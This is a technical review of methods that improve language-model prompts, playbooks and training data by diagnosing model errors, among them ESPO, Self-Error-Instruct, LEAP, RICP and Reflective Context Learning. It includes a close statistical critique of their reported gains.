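Here A* is the accuracy of an ideal prompt, K is the number of strategies, and bₖ is the average shortfall of strategy k. σ is the random spread in a candidate's accuracy, n is the number of validation questions, and B is the number of resamples. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For four strategies, the third term is about 0.67σ. The last term is the loss from choosing the wrong candidate, up to an unspecified constant. Diagnosis affects the formula only through the assumption that it reduces the shortfalls.

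The third term is the benefit of making several tries and keeping the best. It requires the four strategies' random variations to be independent, because if all four candidates did well or badly together, choosing among them would gain nothing. But the strategies share a reflector and a diagnosis in ESPO, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They report a correlation of 0.48 between the questions that pairs of candidates got right, but such a correlation arises whenever some questions are harder than others. They didn't measure whether the candidates' overall accuracies vary together from run to run, which is what the independence assumption concerns.

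The bound can fail even when the candidates are independent. Suppose one strategy is 20 points better than the other three and σ is one point. The best candidate will almost always come from that strategy, so the others add nothing, but the formula still adds 0.67 points.

The last term is also too optimistic. It shrinks towards zero as the number of resamples grows, but every resample comes from the same 30 questions. At 75% accuracy, a score on 30 questions has a standard error of about 8 points, and resampling them can't reduce it. A prompt that scored well on those questions by luck will tend to win the resamples too.

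Liu and colleagues present the bound as an explanation of the design, not a tight guarantee. They say an experiment confirms one of the bound's predictions, that using four strategies without resampling lowers accuracy. On the Tweet dataset, accuracy fell by 1.2 points, or six tweets out of 500, but averaged over all seven datasets, the same change raised accuracy by 1.5 points.

### Diagnosis or guesswork

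A language model could write a plausible list of causes without using the errors, because it has learned how common tasks tend to go wrong. *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this. In that study, GPT-4 critiqued errors made by Llama-2-70B and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old.

In one experiment, Ma and colleagues altered Llama's recorded answers and gave GPT-4 errors that Llama had not made. The resulting prompts did about as well as prompts based on real errors on three of four tasks, and slightly worse on the fourth, counting objects in a list. If the critiques depended on Llama's real errors, these prompts should have been worse.

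Ma and colleagues then compared the object-counting critiques based on Llama's real errors, the false errors, and GPT-3.5's real errors. GPT-4 sorted all the critiques into one shared set of categories. The main categories had similar shares in all three sets of critiques, and the categories found in only one set generally covered less than 2% of the critiques.

A common critique was that the model might not count "a" or "an" as one. This critique made up 12% of critiques for the false errors, 20% for Llama's real errors and 22.7% for GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 sometimes raised this point even when the prompt already covered it. From the second round on, more than half of its critiques repeated an earlier critique of the same prompt.

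This looks like guesswork, but the comparison covers only one task, and Llama and GPT-3.5 may have made similar counting mistakes. Ma and colleagues also found that reflection could help. When they searched for better wordings of prompts that had gone through one or two rounds of reflection, the best results on most tasks beat those from rewording the original prompts. Reflection had therefore added useful content, whether from the errors or from a good guess.

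When ESPO's reflector sorted the same errors three times, 82.4% of them landed in equivalent clusters each time. Liu and colleagues also checked 50 assignments themselves and judged 88% of them coherent. Both results show that the clusters are orderly, but a reflector with a stock list of causes could also sort errors consistently without identifying why the model failed.

In a newer test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*) gave the optimizer wrong answer keys for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with made-up operators. Accuracy didn't fall significantly on any of these tasks, though leaving out the answer key lowered it on the logic puzzles. With 30 runs per condition, the main tests had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so they could have missed a smaller one.

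Even when the answer keys are wrong, the outputs can still show a reflector that the model keeps running out of space or giving up. When Melcer and colleagues asked for a better prompt without showing any outputs, the results on two of the three datasets were worse than with feedback. So the outputs seem to help, even if the optimizer often draws only general advice from them, such as to reason step by step.

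In one of their cases, the model answered "unknown" to every puzzle in a batch of three logic puzzles. The feedback identified this pattern but gave a false explanation, that such puzzles always have definite answers. The new prompt repeated this claim and scored higher because "unknown" is rarely the right answer. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis behind a new prompt is correct.

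There is also evidence that failures are more useful than successes for revising a prompt. In *STEVE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) optimized prompts for GPT-3.5 on three reasoning tasks. Critiques of wrong answers raised the average score from 81.0% to 89.3%, while critiques of correct answers lowered it to 79.8%. The reflector evidently needs mistakes to critique, but this result doesn't show that it identifies their causes. Xu and colleagues repeated their main comparison with GPT-5.4 models, but not this test.

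They also found that revising a prompt only to fix failures can eventually lower accuracy. In one run, accuracy rose to 88.9% and then fell to 73.2% after twelve steps, by which point the prompt had more than 1,000 tokens. STEVE therefore tests each new prompt on 20 questions that the original prompt answered correctly.

Some edits appear to come from particular outputs. A prompt printed in *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) includes a warning against endlessly repeating "Lost/Found", a problem that would be hard to guess from the task alone. Liu and colleagues don't report a more direct test, which would be to give errors made under a different prompt to the reflector and check whether its clusters change.

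A correct diagnosis helps only if the editing model follows it. In *Revisiting Prompt Optimization with Large Reasoning Models*, Srivastava and Yao (2025) used several models to improve instructions for finding events in text. DeepSeek-R1 usually changed only the event definitions named in the feedback, whereas some other models rewrote nearly every definition. DeepSeek-R1's prompts were also the shortest and the most effective.

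Other recent methods give the reflector successes to compare with the failures, much as Training-Free GRPO does. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) pairs a failed run with earlier successful runs of the same task, and adds nothing if it has no suitable success. *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) looks for a set of similar questions with many errors, adds nearby questions the model got right, and asks for an edit based on the difference. Such comparisons should make stock explanations less likely, because the cause has to be something the successes lack.

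Changing the prompt may not fix some errors. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) tracked how scores changed after each type of diagnosis. On HotpotQA, some of the largest gains followed diagnoses of concrete faults, such as quoting the wrong stretch of text. In mathematics, persistent failures often took several revisions. These are only associations, but they suggest that an instruction works best when the model already has the skill and needs to be told when to use it. When the model lacks the skill, the error types may be more useful for deciding what training data to make.

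## Self-Error-Instruct: from error types to principles and training data

In *Self-Error-Instruct*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) sort a model's mathematical errors into types, as ESPO does, but use the types to generate training problems instead of revising a prompt. They argue that problems based on one failure at a time resemble that failure too closely.

### From failures to practice problems

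1. **Find failures.** The model answers about 15,000 training questions, half from GSM8K and half from MATH, a set of competition problems. Yu and colleagues keep the questions it gets wrong.
2. **Describe.** GPT-4o reads each failure on its own, along with the correct solution, and writes a key phrase for the mistake.
3. **Cluster.** GPT-4o reads the whole list of phrases and groups them into named error types. The researchers merge duplicates and delete any type that isn't really an error.
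4. **Generate.** For one error type at a time, GPT-4o gets the type's name, five failed questions and three problems it has already written for that type. It writes 20 harder problems with solutions.
5. **Select.** Each new problem and its solution serve as a worked example while the model answers 100 training questions, 50 that it had failed and 50 that it had got right. The 5% of problems that lead to the most correct answers go into the training data.
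6. **Train.** The model trains on the selected problems, and the process starts again.

Over three rounds, the method generates 30,000 problems and keeps 1,500. For the main results, Yu and colleagues trained the original model once on all 1,500, because training in three stages usually did worse. Mathstral-7B scored 48.0% on MATH after staged training, compared with 52.6% without any training on these problems.

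In step 4, GPT-4o gets the failed questions but not the model's wrong answers, so the name of the error type is its only information about what went wrong. A vague name, such as the published type "Calculation Errors", gives it little information about the mistakes.

The selection step takes a lot of computation, since testing 30,000 problems on 100 questions each means generating three million answers. It also doesn't check whether a problem corrects the type of error it was written for. A problem scores well if it helps with any of the 100 questions, which puts problems for rare error types at a disadvantage.

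### Error types against isolated failures

The table gives average percent accuracy on six mathematics tests. For problems based on one failure each, it shows the better result from two earlier methods, LLMs-as-Instructors and LLM2LLM.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathstral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 32.8 | 52.9 |
| The failed questions themselves | 29.4 | 47.9 | 47.6 |
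| New problems, each based on one failure | 35.6 | 55.1 | 52.1 |
| New problems based on mixed failures | 34.0 | 54.6 | 51.3 |
| New problems based on error types, chosen at random | 35.8 | 55.3 | 52.3 |
| New problems based on error types, best 5% | 37.1 | 57.7 | 53.9 |

Two of the tests come from GSM8K and MATH, and the other four come from school, SAT and college mathematics. Llama gained 1.6 points on the two tests from familiar sources and 1.8 on the other four, so its improvement carried over to new sources. Mathstral gained 1.7 points on the first two and 0.6 on the other four.

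Qwen gained 20 and 27 points, but most of the improvement probably has little to do with error types. Training on the original GSM8K and MATH questions alone raised its average by 15 points. Before training, it scored 50.5% on MATH but only 3.9% on a set of Chinese high-school problems, which suggests it often failed to give answers in the expected form. Yu and colleagues also report a second starting score for Qwen on MATH, 32.3%, without explaining the difference.

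The full method beats methods that generate problems from isolated failures by 1.5 to 2.6 points. However, its 1,500 problems are the best of 30,000, while the earlier methods generated only 1,500 and used them without this selection. When Yu and colleagues picked 1,500 of their own problems at random, the lead shrank to about 0.2 points for each model, so nearly all of it depends on selection. One more correct answer on the 102-question SAT test would raise the six-test average by almost 0.2 points. A fairer test would generate 30,000 problems from isolated failures and select the best 1,500.

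The comparison with mixed failures is better evidence for clustering. Both methods give GPT-4o eight examples at a time, but only in the full method do the examples share an error type. The full method scores 2.6 to 3.1 points higher. Yu and colleagues describe the mixed version inconsistently, in one place as 1,500 generated problems and in another as the best 1,500 of 30,000. If its problems weren't selected, the right comparison is with the randomly chosen problems, which score 0.7 to 1.8 points higher than the mixed version.

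Mixing failures also did worse than using them one at a time, so the benefit appears to come from grouping similar errors rather than from pooling alone. Each score seems to come from a single training run, though, so the smaller differences could be noise.

### LEAP: many principles or a short list

Earlier methods turned mistakes into prompt text instead of training data. *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) introduced LEAP, which needs only a few solved examples, usually three. The model answers each example 15 times without seeing its solution. For every wrong answer, it compares its reasoning with the correct solution and writes a general principle. The prompt for new questions then includes these principles and the solved examples.

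In one case, the model gave 2 as the logarithm of 9 to base 1/3, when the correct answer is −2. It used this mistake to write a principle about checking the powers of the base. The model had answered 7/2 when asked for the logarithm of 125√5 to base √5, but it gave the correct answer, 7, with the principle in its prompt.

LEAP has two versions. One puts all the principles drawn from individual mistakes in the prompt, and the other first has the model condense them into about five. Both start from the same mistakes, so comparing them tests the effect of condensing rather than of seeing more evidence. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on four main benchmarks, followed by the largest difference between the versions in each direction across all the tests.

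| Task | Model | No principles | One per mistake | Condensed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-4 | 36.4 | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | GPT-4 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 78.6 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| MATH | GPT-4 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.0 |
| Picking a humorous change to a name | GPT-3.5 | 60.1 | 53.5 | 68.1 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | GPT-3.5 | 93.9 | 94.8 | 88.0 |

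Neither version is consistently better. Across all published combinations of model and task with solved examples in the prompt, separate principles did better in 45, condensed ones did better in 37, and 15 were ties. Zhang and colleagues also found no pattern, and recommend trying both on a validation set.

Condensing can help when the separate principles are repetitive or too specific. On HotpotQA, Gemini Pro's principles were correct but closely tied to the examples they came from, and they lowered its score from 28.3% to 23.7%. Condensing them raised the score to 25.5%, which was still lower than with no principles.

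Condensing can also remove the useful part. Given a single mistake from a task on logical expressions, GPT-3.5 wrote that a double negation cancels out, which is directly relevant. GPT-4's condensed list for the same task begins with advice to be clear and avoid redundancy. This did little harm, because GPT-4 already got almost every question right.

The evidence that LEAP helps is mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that at least one of its two versions beat ordinary prompting in 37 of 42 combinations on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. But those 42 cover only the 14 tasks where they considered the differences most meaningful. On the other 13 tasks, at least one version beat ordinary prompting in only 10 of 39 combinations. GPT-4 already had a perfect score on some of these tasks, but on others both versions lowered the scores. Taking the better of two versions after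 seeing the results also overstates the benefit.

### RICP: general principles and specific ones

LEAP uses the same principles for every question. *Retrieved In-Context Principles from Previous Mistakes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes RICP, which combines shared principles with others chosen for each question.

A stronger model, the teacher, reads each of a student model's mistakes and writes a short reason, such as "Overlooking Details", and several specific insights. RICP clusters the mistakes by reason, and the teacher writes *task-level principles* from a sample of each cluster. When a new question arrives, RICP no longer needs the teacher. It finds similar questions in each cluster that the student got wrong, gathers the insights from those mistakes, removes redundant ones, and adds the rest to the prompt as *question-level principles*.

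One question was how much to pay for a $15 pizza with a one-fifth tip. GPT-3.5 answered $3, which is only the tip. One of the task-level principles was to double-check arithmetic, which wouldn't have helped because the arithmetic was correct. A question-level principle, to include every component, such as base fees, addressed the mistake much more directly. With both kinds of principle in its prompt, the model answered $18.

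Across seven reasoning benchmarks, RICP raised GPT-3.5's average from 55.3% to 59.6% without worked examples and from 61.1% to 63.6% with them. Worked examples alone therefore helped more than RICP alone.

Sun and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn on two of the benchmarks, MathQA and LogiQA, and accuracy fell in every case. Removing the question-level principles lowered it most, markedly in some settings. Removing the task-level principles had a smaller effect, and they suggest that the question-level principles partly overlap with them. They attribute the drop from removing the clustering to a narrower range of errors in the prompt.

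So the most useful text came from critiques of single mistakes. Clustering helped to choose a varied set of these critiques, but the principles written from whole clusters mattered less. The insights also have to fit the question, because the student sometimes did worse with randomly chosen insights than with none.

The task-level principles, like some critiques in prompt optimization, may be generic advice that depends little on the student's errors. For mathematics, the teacher's lists for GPT-3.5 and Qwen-Turbo both include advice to check units, double-check the work and understand the context.

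RICP gave little benefit in a later test with five newer small models. In *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models*, Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran (2025) found that it lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points on medical questions and 1.1 on law, and raised it by 1.2 on mathematics. Their own method clusters similar questions, whether or not a student model got them wrong. For each cluster, GPT-5 writes an instruction with background facts, a procedure and common mistakes. Adding the five most relevant instructions to the prompt raised the averages by 10.6, 3.3 and 2.4 points, respectively.

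They also varied how many questions GPT-5 used for each instruction. The table shows the gain in points on medical questions over a prompt with no instructions.

| Questions behind each instruction | Three instructions in the prompt | Five instructions in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 11.0 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| 27 | 4.0 | – |

For this kind of task, clusters of three questions did about as well as single questions and needed only a third as many instructions. Larger clusters did worse, probably because one short instruction can't include all the facts that many different questions require.

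Alkiek and colleagues also tested which part of an instruction fixed which errors. The background facts alone corrected the answers to about 20% of the medical questions that a model got wrong in all five attempts. The procedures and the warnings about common mistakes helped only with questions that the model sometimes got right. A warning can help a model choose between answers it might already give, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks.

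### Wrong and right answers without explanations

LEAP and RICP both assume that a model benefits from having its mistakes explained. *No Need for Explanations* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with three prompts that each contained the same eight mathematics questions.

- **Right answers only.** Each question comes with a correct step-by-step answer.
- **With explanations.** Each question comes with a wrong answer, an explanation of the error, and a correct answer.
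- **Without explanations.** Each question comes with the same wrong and correct answers, and the model has to work out the difference.

Weaker models supplied the wrong answers, and GPT-4 wrote the explanations. The researchers checked the explanations, then tested the prompts on seven models and four mathematics datasets. The table shows how many points higher the version without explanations scored on average. The two judging tasks use F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and the others use accuracy.

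| Task | Compared with right answers only | Compared with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a new problem | +1.6 | +1.9 |
| Correct a wrong answer | +4.4 | +2.2 |
| Judge a whole answer | +5.6 | +6.2 |
| Judge one step | +3.7 | +0.5 |

Leaving out the explanations gave better results in 88% of combinations of model, dataset and task. The advantage was smallest for judging a single step, where knowing exactly where an error lies should matter most. On new problems, the advantage was also small for the two strongest models, Llama 3 70B and WizardLM, averaging under one point for each.

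Wrong answers in the prompt could lower a model's accuracy, with or without explanations. The original version of the model Command R solved 77.6% of the problems in one dataset after seeing only right answers. This fell to 70.1% when the prompt included wrong answers and to 69.6% when it also explained them.

Prompt length doesn't account for the average gain from showing wrong answers instead of right ones. Increasing the number of correct examples from eight to fourteen made the prompt with right answers about as long as the one with wrong answers and no explanations. The prompt with wrong answers still did better on average in every comparison except one, which was a tie.

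Alazraki and colleagues tested whether the models had understood the errors by asking them to explain new wrong answers. Four annotators rated 300 of these explanations from 0 to 2 without knowing which prompt had produced them. The average was 0.68 when the prompt contained only right answers, 1.01 when it included explained mistakes, and 0.98 when it included unexplained ones. The models could therefore explain new errors about equally well whether or not the mistakes in the prompt came with explanations.

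Alazraki and colleagues think the models imitated the explanations too closely. Models that had seen explanations wrote longer ones, averaging 373 characters compared with 237, and reused more of the wording they had seen. Imitation is a plausible reason for the worse judgements, because the models wrote an explanation before each judgement. It is less clear why imitation would affect new problems, where the models only had to give a solution.

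The result conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' view that explicit principles are the key to learning from wrong examples. They based this view partly on their attempt to reproduce an earlier method that showed models wrong answers without explanations. In their tests, the method did no better than ordinary prompting. But it created its wrong answers by shuffling the numbers and equations in correct ones. Real mistakes may be more informative because they show where a plausible line of reasoning goes wrong.

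Each explanation in the experiment concerned one wrong answer, and no prompt contained a principle drawn from several, so the results don't show that general principles are useless. The experiment also covered only mathematics and examples in a prompt, not training.

### What a name adds

A model can apparently learn from a pattern of errors that nobody has put into words. Self-Error-Instruct also relies on a model learning from a pattern that isn't described to it. GPT-4o uses the names of the error types to write problems, but the target model is trained only on the problems and their solutions.

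The names are still useful to developers, who can read a principle, delete it if it is wrong, and count how many failures belong to each error type. The names might also help users learn when to distrust a model, if people can use such descriptions. Pairs of wrong and right answers offer none of these benefits, because what the model learns from them stays hidden.

When Yu and colleagues reviewed their clusters, they found that their automatic checker had marked some correct answers as wrong. GPT-4o usually recognised that these answers were correct and could group them under a name such as "No Error". The name exposed the checker's mistake, and the researchers removed the cluster before generating problems from it. If the same answers had gone into a prompt as unexplained examples of mistakes, the model might have learned to avoid correct reasoning, and the developers would have had no label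 to help them notice the problem.

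## Reflective Context Learning: a controlled test of one run against several

The methods described so far usually differ in several ways at once from the methods they are compared with, so it is hard to tell how much of a gain comes from reading outputs together. Vassilyev and colleagues tried to isolate this effect with a system they call Reflective Context Learning (RCL). They kept the models, tasks and number of training steps the same, and added one mechanism at a time.

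### The setup

RCL follows the usual loop, in which a reflector diagnoses an agent's failed runs and an editing model updates the agent's playbook. Claude Opus 4.6 did both jobs. The agent was one of two smaller models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ("Lite") or GPT-5.4 Nano ("Nano"). After 30 training steps, the agent was tested on new tasks from one of three benchmarks.

- **AppWorld**, the simulated phone errands, has a Normal test of 168 tasks and a harder Challenge test of 417.
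- **BrowseComp+** has 150 research questions, which the agent answers using a search tool.
- **RewardBench2** has 281 test items. In each, the agent scores several replies to the same request and picks the best.

The AppWorld playbook started with nine entries, including instructions to loop through every page of results and to look people up in the phone's contacts. Those are the lessons from the playlist and roommate failures that Zhang and colleagues use as worked examples, so some of the most obvious shared errors were gone before training began.

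### The two baselines

The main baseline is ACE, the playbook method of Zhang and colleagues. Each entry in an ACE playbook has counters for how often it helped or harmed. The editing model writes only a few new entries after each run, and ordinary code merges them into the playbook. This avoids having a model rewrite all the notes at every step, which can erase much of their content. In one AppWorld test of an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, a single rewrite cut the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored with no notes.

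ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4% with the model DeepSeek-V3.1, but it needs reliable feedback. When ACE learned during the test without the correct answers, accuracy at labelling terms in financial documents fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

Vassilyev and colleagues used a simplified ACE that learns from one failed run per step. The original learns from successes too.

The other baseline is *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a prompt optimizer and ESPO's main rival. GEPA runs a prompt on a few randomly chosen tasks, three in this study. The reflector reads those runs together, with their scores and any written feedback, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA scores it on a validation set and adds it to a pool.

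GEPA picks the prompt to revise at random from those that have the top score on at least one validation task, favouring those that lead on many. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore be chosen because it solves something the others can't. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3-8B, Agrawal and colleagues measured an average gain of 12.4 points with this rule and 6.1 points when GEPA always revised the prompt with the best average. Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the same model's average from 45.2% to 54.9% using about 3,900 attempts per benchmark, while GRPO reached 48.9% with 24,000.

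GEPA already reads several runs at once, but comparing it with ACE is a weak test of whether this helps, because GEPA also rewrites whole prompts, keeps a set of them and selects among them using validation tasks.

### Three ways to use several runs

Vassilyev and colleagues tested three designs that are easy to confuse. In this diagram, A, B and C are different tasks.

- **Batching:** failure on A → diagnosis A; failure on B → diagnosis B; failure on C → diagnosis C. Then all three diagnoses → editing model → new playbook.
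- **Batched reflection:** failures on A, B and C → one reflector call → joint diagnosis → editing model → new playbook.
- **Grouped rollouts:** a success and a failure on A → reflector → diagnosis of the difference → editing model → new playbook.

Batched reflection resembles ProTeGi's practice of showing a model several errors at once. With grouped rollouts, the agent attempts each task three times. If all three attempts fail, the reflector diagnoses one of the failures as usual, so the method still learns from groups that Training-Free GRPO would skip.

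### What each design changed

The table gives test scores in percent. "Full RCL" combines batching and grouped rollouts with four other mechanisms: the reflector fills in a structured diagnosis, the agent retries tasks it failed earlier, the editing model gets a running log of past edits, and the reflector gets an extra run in which the agent notes which playbook entries it used.

| Test and agent | Starting playbook | GEPA | ACE | ACE + batching | ACE + grouped rollouts | Full RCL |
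|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld Normal, Lite | 78.0 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 88.7 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| AppWorld Normal, Nano | 81.5 | 76.2 | 86.9 | 87.2 | 86.8 | 89.1 |
| AppWorld Challenge, Lite | 64.3 | 62.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 | 72.4 | 71.9 |
| AppWorld Challenge, Nano | 75.8 | 66.7 | 80.7 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 83.7 |
| BrowseComp+, Lite | 28.9 | 35.3 | 37.3 | 31.3 | 38.7 | 37.3 |
| BrowseComp+, Nano | 40.7 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 48.3 | 50.7 | 51.3 |
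| RewardBench2, Lite | 75.9 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 82.9 | 81.5 | 82.4 |
| RewardBench2, Nano | 67.2 | 76.5 | 62.7 | 63.6 | 77.8 | 69.8 |

Batching three failures improved on ACE in six of the eight rows, but by only 0.9 points on average. Its largest gain was 5.4 points, on AppWorld Normal with Lite, and its largest loss was 6.0 points, on BrowseComp+, also with Lite. Grouped rollouts helped in seven rows and gained 3.3 points on average. Nearly 60% of that average comes from a 15.1-point gain on RewardBench2 with Nano.

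Neither comparison holds the amount of evidence constant. Over 30 steps, ACE learns from at most 30 failures and the batching version from up to 90. A fairer test of pooling would give ACE 90 steps with one failure each.

The test of batched reflection was better controlled, because both versions got three failures per step and differed only in where they combined them. With the Lite agent, reading the failures together beat diagnosing them separately by 4.6 points on AppWorld Challenge and 9.4 on BrowseComp+, but lost by 3.6 on AppWorld Normal. If the version with separate diagnoses is the one in the table, joint reading scored about 40.7% on BrowseComp+, compared with 37.3% for plain ACE. Most of the 9.4 points would then make up for what batching with separate diagnoses had lost relative to plain ACE.

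Vassilyev and colleagues list the effects of batch size among their analyses, but they compare only batches of one and three, so their results can't show where a larger batch would start to help or hurt.

Improving the diagnosis of a single failure helped at least as much as any of this pooling. In the structured diagnosis, the reflector classifies the failure as fixable, a matter of luck or beyond the agent, then identifies its root cause and what the playbook lacks. Adding only this diagnosis to ACE raised scores by 3.5 points on average, without extra runs, compared with 3.2 points for full RCL, which has all six mechanisms.

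### Removing batching from the full system

Removing batching from full RCL lowered the score in seven of the eight rows. On BrowseComp+ with Nano, the score fell by 14.6 points, although adding batching to plain ACE had lowered it by 1.7 points. Vassilyev and colleagues conclude that a mechanism's value depends on which other mechanisms are present.

The drop is strangely large. The reduced system scored 36.7%, which is below ACE, which has none of the six mechanisms, and even below the starting playbook. The rule for replaying earlier failures may explain this. As written, it fills half of each batch with them, rounded down, so a batch of one would contain none. Removing batching would therefore also remove replay, and removing replay alone lowered the score by 18.0 points in this row. If the code follows the published formula, the 14.6-point drop can't all be due to batching. The code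 may work differently, since the agent attempts more tasks in each step than end up in the batch.

### How much could be chance

A score on a small test is imprecise. If two versions have true success rates p₁ and p₂ and each takes a test of n items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For batching on BrowseComp+ with Lite, the rates are about 0.373 and 0.313 and n is 150, so the standard error is 5.5 points. About 95% of chance differences would be within 10.7 points of zero (1.96 standard errors). The table shows the same calculation for the main results. The figures for batched reflection depend on the assumption that the version with separate diagnoses scored the same as ACE with batching.

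| Comparison | Test items | Difference in points | Difference in items | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batching added to ACE, AppWorld Normal, Lite | 168 | +5.4 | 9 | ±7.4 |
| Batching added to ACE, BrowseComp+, Lite | 150 | −6.0 | 9 | ±10.7 |
| Joint instead of separate reflection, AppWorld Challenge, Lite | 417 | +4.6 | 19 | ±6.0 |
| Joint instead of separate reflection, BrowseComp+, Lite | 150 | +9.4 | 14 | ±10.8 |
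| Joint instead of separate reflection, AppWorld Normal, Lite | 168 | −3.6 | 6 | ±7.2 |
| Grouped rollouts added to ACE, RewardBench2, Nano | 281 | +15.1 | 42 | ±7.5 |
| Batching removed from full RCL, BrowseComp+, Nano | 150 | −14.6 | 22 | ±11.1 |

Only the last two differences exceed their margins. The gain from grouped rollouts is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be sampling error. The loss from removing batching is about 2.6 standard errors, but it is one of the largest of 48 differences in the same ablation table. If none of those differences reflected a real effect, two or three would still be expected to exceed a 95% margin by chance.

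These margins are probably too wide, because both versions answered the same questions. McNemar's test accounts for this. Under that test, a net difference of k questions is significant if the two versions got different results on fewer than about k²/3.84 questions. For joint reflection, that limit is 51 of the 150 questions on BrowseComp+ and 94 of the 417 tasks on AppWorld Challenge. The actual number of differing results could well be lower in both cases, so these two gains may be real. The two batching results are each a net change of nine, which lowers the limit to 21. An agent that repeats long searches could easily change its result on more than 21 questions by chance.

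Some of the scores also appear to be averages over repeated tests. Batching with Nano scored 48.3% on 150 questions, but 72 correct answers would give 48.0% and 73 would give 48.7%. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in the agent's answers, but not the effect of which questions are in the test.

### Training the same system twice

Repeating the training can also produce a different playbook, and Vassilyev and colleagues report no repeated training runs. In *Harness as a Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran ACE six times with identical settings, using GPT-5.4 Nano on the same 417 AppWorld Challenge tasks. Scores ranged from 64.7% to 75.3%, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. With that much variation, two single runs of the same method could easily differ by up to about 10 points. Every AppWorld difference between ACE and batching is smaller than that. However, ACE learned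 from only 42 tasks in those six runs, so longer training might give steadier results.

RCL's results also show signs of similar variation. In a separate experiment, Vassilyev and colleagues compared starting playbooks of different quality. The best one is almost word for word the playbook from the main experiments, but full RCL's lead over ACE on AppWorld Challenge was 0.9 points with this playbook, compared with 2.8 in the main results.

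They also tracked the Lite agent on 57 AppWorld tasks throughout training. Batching reached the highest peak score, 93.0%, but its scores varied more in the middle of training. This is surprising because batching is meant to reduce noise, although each task is worth 1.8 points on a set this small.

The paper measures forgetting as the share of tasks solved at least once in the last five steps minus the share solved now. This gap averaged 12.8 points for full RCL, but luck could produce nearly the same figure. An agent with an unchanging playbook and an 88% chance of solving each task would solve almost all of them at least once in five steps but only 88% at any one step, a gap of 12 points without any forgetting.

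The repeated runs by Li and colleagues give clearer support for pooling separate diagnoses. The researchers also trained a version of ACE that edits the playbook after every ten tasks, using ten separate diagnoses. It averaged 74.9% over six runs, compared with 69.9% for the version that learned from 42 tasks one at a time. Both versions made about 42 updates, so the difference reflects how much evidence went into each update. The difference is about three standard errors, allowing for variation between runs.

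A single run of ACE that learned from all 417 tasks one at a time scored 74.3% and cost $324, compared with $116 for the batched version. So on AppWorld, pooling diagnoses seems to save money without losing accuracy, but it isn't clear that pooling extracts more from the same runs.

### Do the failures share a cause?

Vassilyev and colleagues suggest that joint reading helps when the failures share a pattern that the reflector can find, and hurts when they are diverse and need separate fixes. This explanation is plausible and fits the starting scores. An agent that already solves most AppWorld Normal tasks has few failures left, and those may have little in common, whereas one that fails most BrowseComp+ questions is more likely to be repeating the same mistakes.

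But Reflective Context Learning describes BrowseComp+ differently depending on the result it is explaining. It calls the benchmark's failures diverse to explain why batching lowers the score, then groups it with the harder tasks, where failures are coherent, to explain why joint reflection raises the score. The paper tries to reconcile the two by arguing that the editing model is the weak point, because it handles three competing recommendations poorly, whereas the reflector can combine three runs into one. That could be right, but the paper never measures how similar the failures are, so its explanation could fit almost any pattern of gains and losses.

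Reflective Context Learning's experiments with different models give some support to the idea that editing is a separate skill. The best result on AppWorld Challenge, 74.1%, came from using Opus as the reflector and the cheaper Claude Sonnet as the editor. Opus was not consistently the best editor, and the paper suggests that a very capable model may over-interpret a diagnosis instead of carrying it out. A direct check would be whether a better editor removes the loss from batching on BrowseComp+.

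The results from an empty playbook also fit the idea of shared causes. After 30 steps on AppWorld Challenge, ACE scored 44.2% and full RCL scored 72.4%, a gap far too large to be sampling error. Without a playbook, many failures probably share basic causes, such as not reading every page. But full RCL differs from ACE in six ways, and the experiment doesn't show which of them produced the gap.

*Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* comes closer to a direct test. It compares a prompt edit based on related HotpotQA examples with one based on randomly chosen examples, where both sets include failures and successes. The related examples raised accuracy on 500 test questions from 51.4% to 60.4%, and the random ones raised it to 59.0%. The difference of seven questions could easily be chance. The edit based on related examples may still be safer, since it broke 9 previously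 correct answers and the other broke 14. On this evidence, choosing failures with a shared cause matters less than the explanation implies, at least when one simple error is so common that a random sample will include it.

### Adding a success for comparison

Showing successes made a larger difference in the same experiment. An edit based on related failures alone reached 54.6%, 5.8 points less than an edit that also used successes. The first fixed 35 answers and broke 19, while the second fixed 54 and broke 9. The two edits' results can differ on at most 117 questions, the sum of these four numbers. Even if they differed on all 117, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, according to McNemar's test. However, each figure comes from a single edit, and another attempt with the same examples might do better or worse.

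Most of the failures gave the answer in the wrong form, such as a whole sentence instead of a name. The successes showed the right form, and the resulting instruction was to return only the exact short answer.

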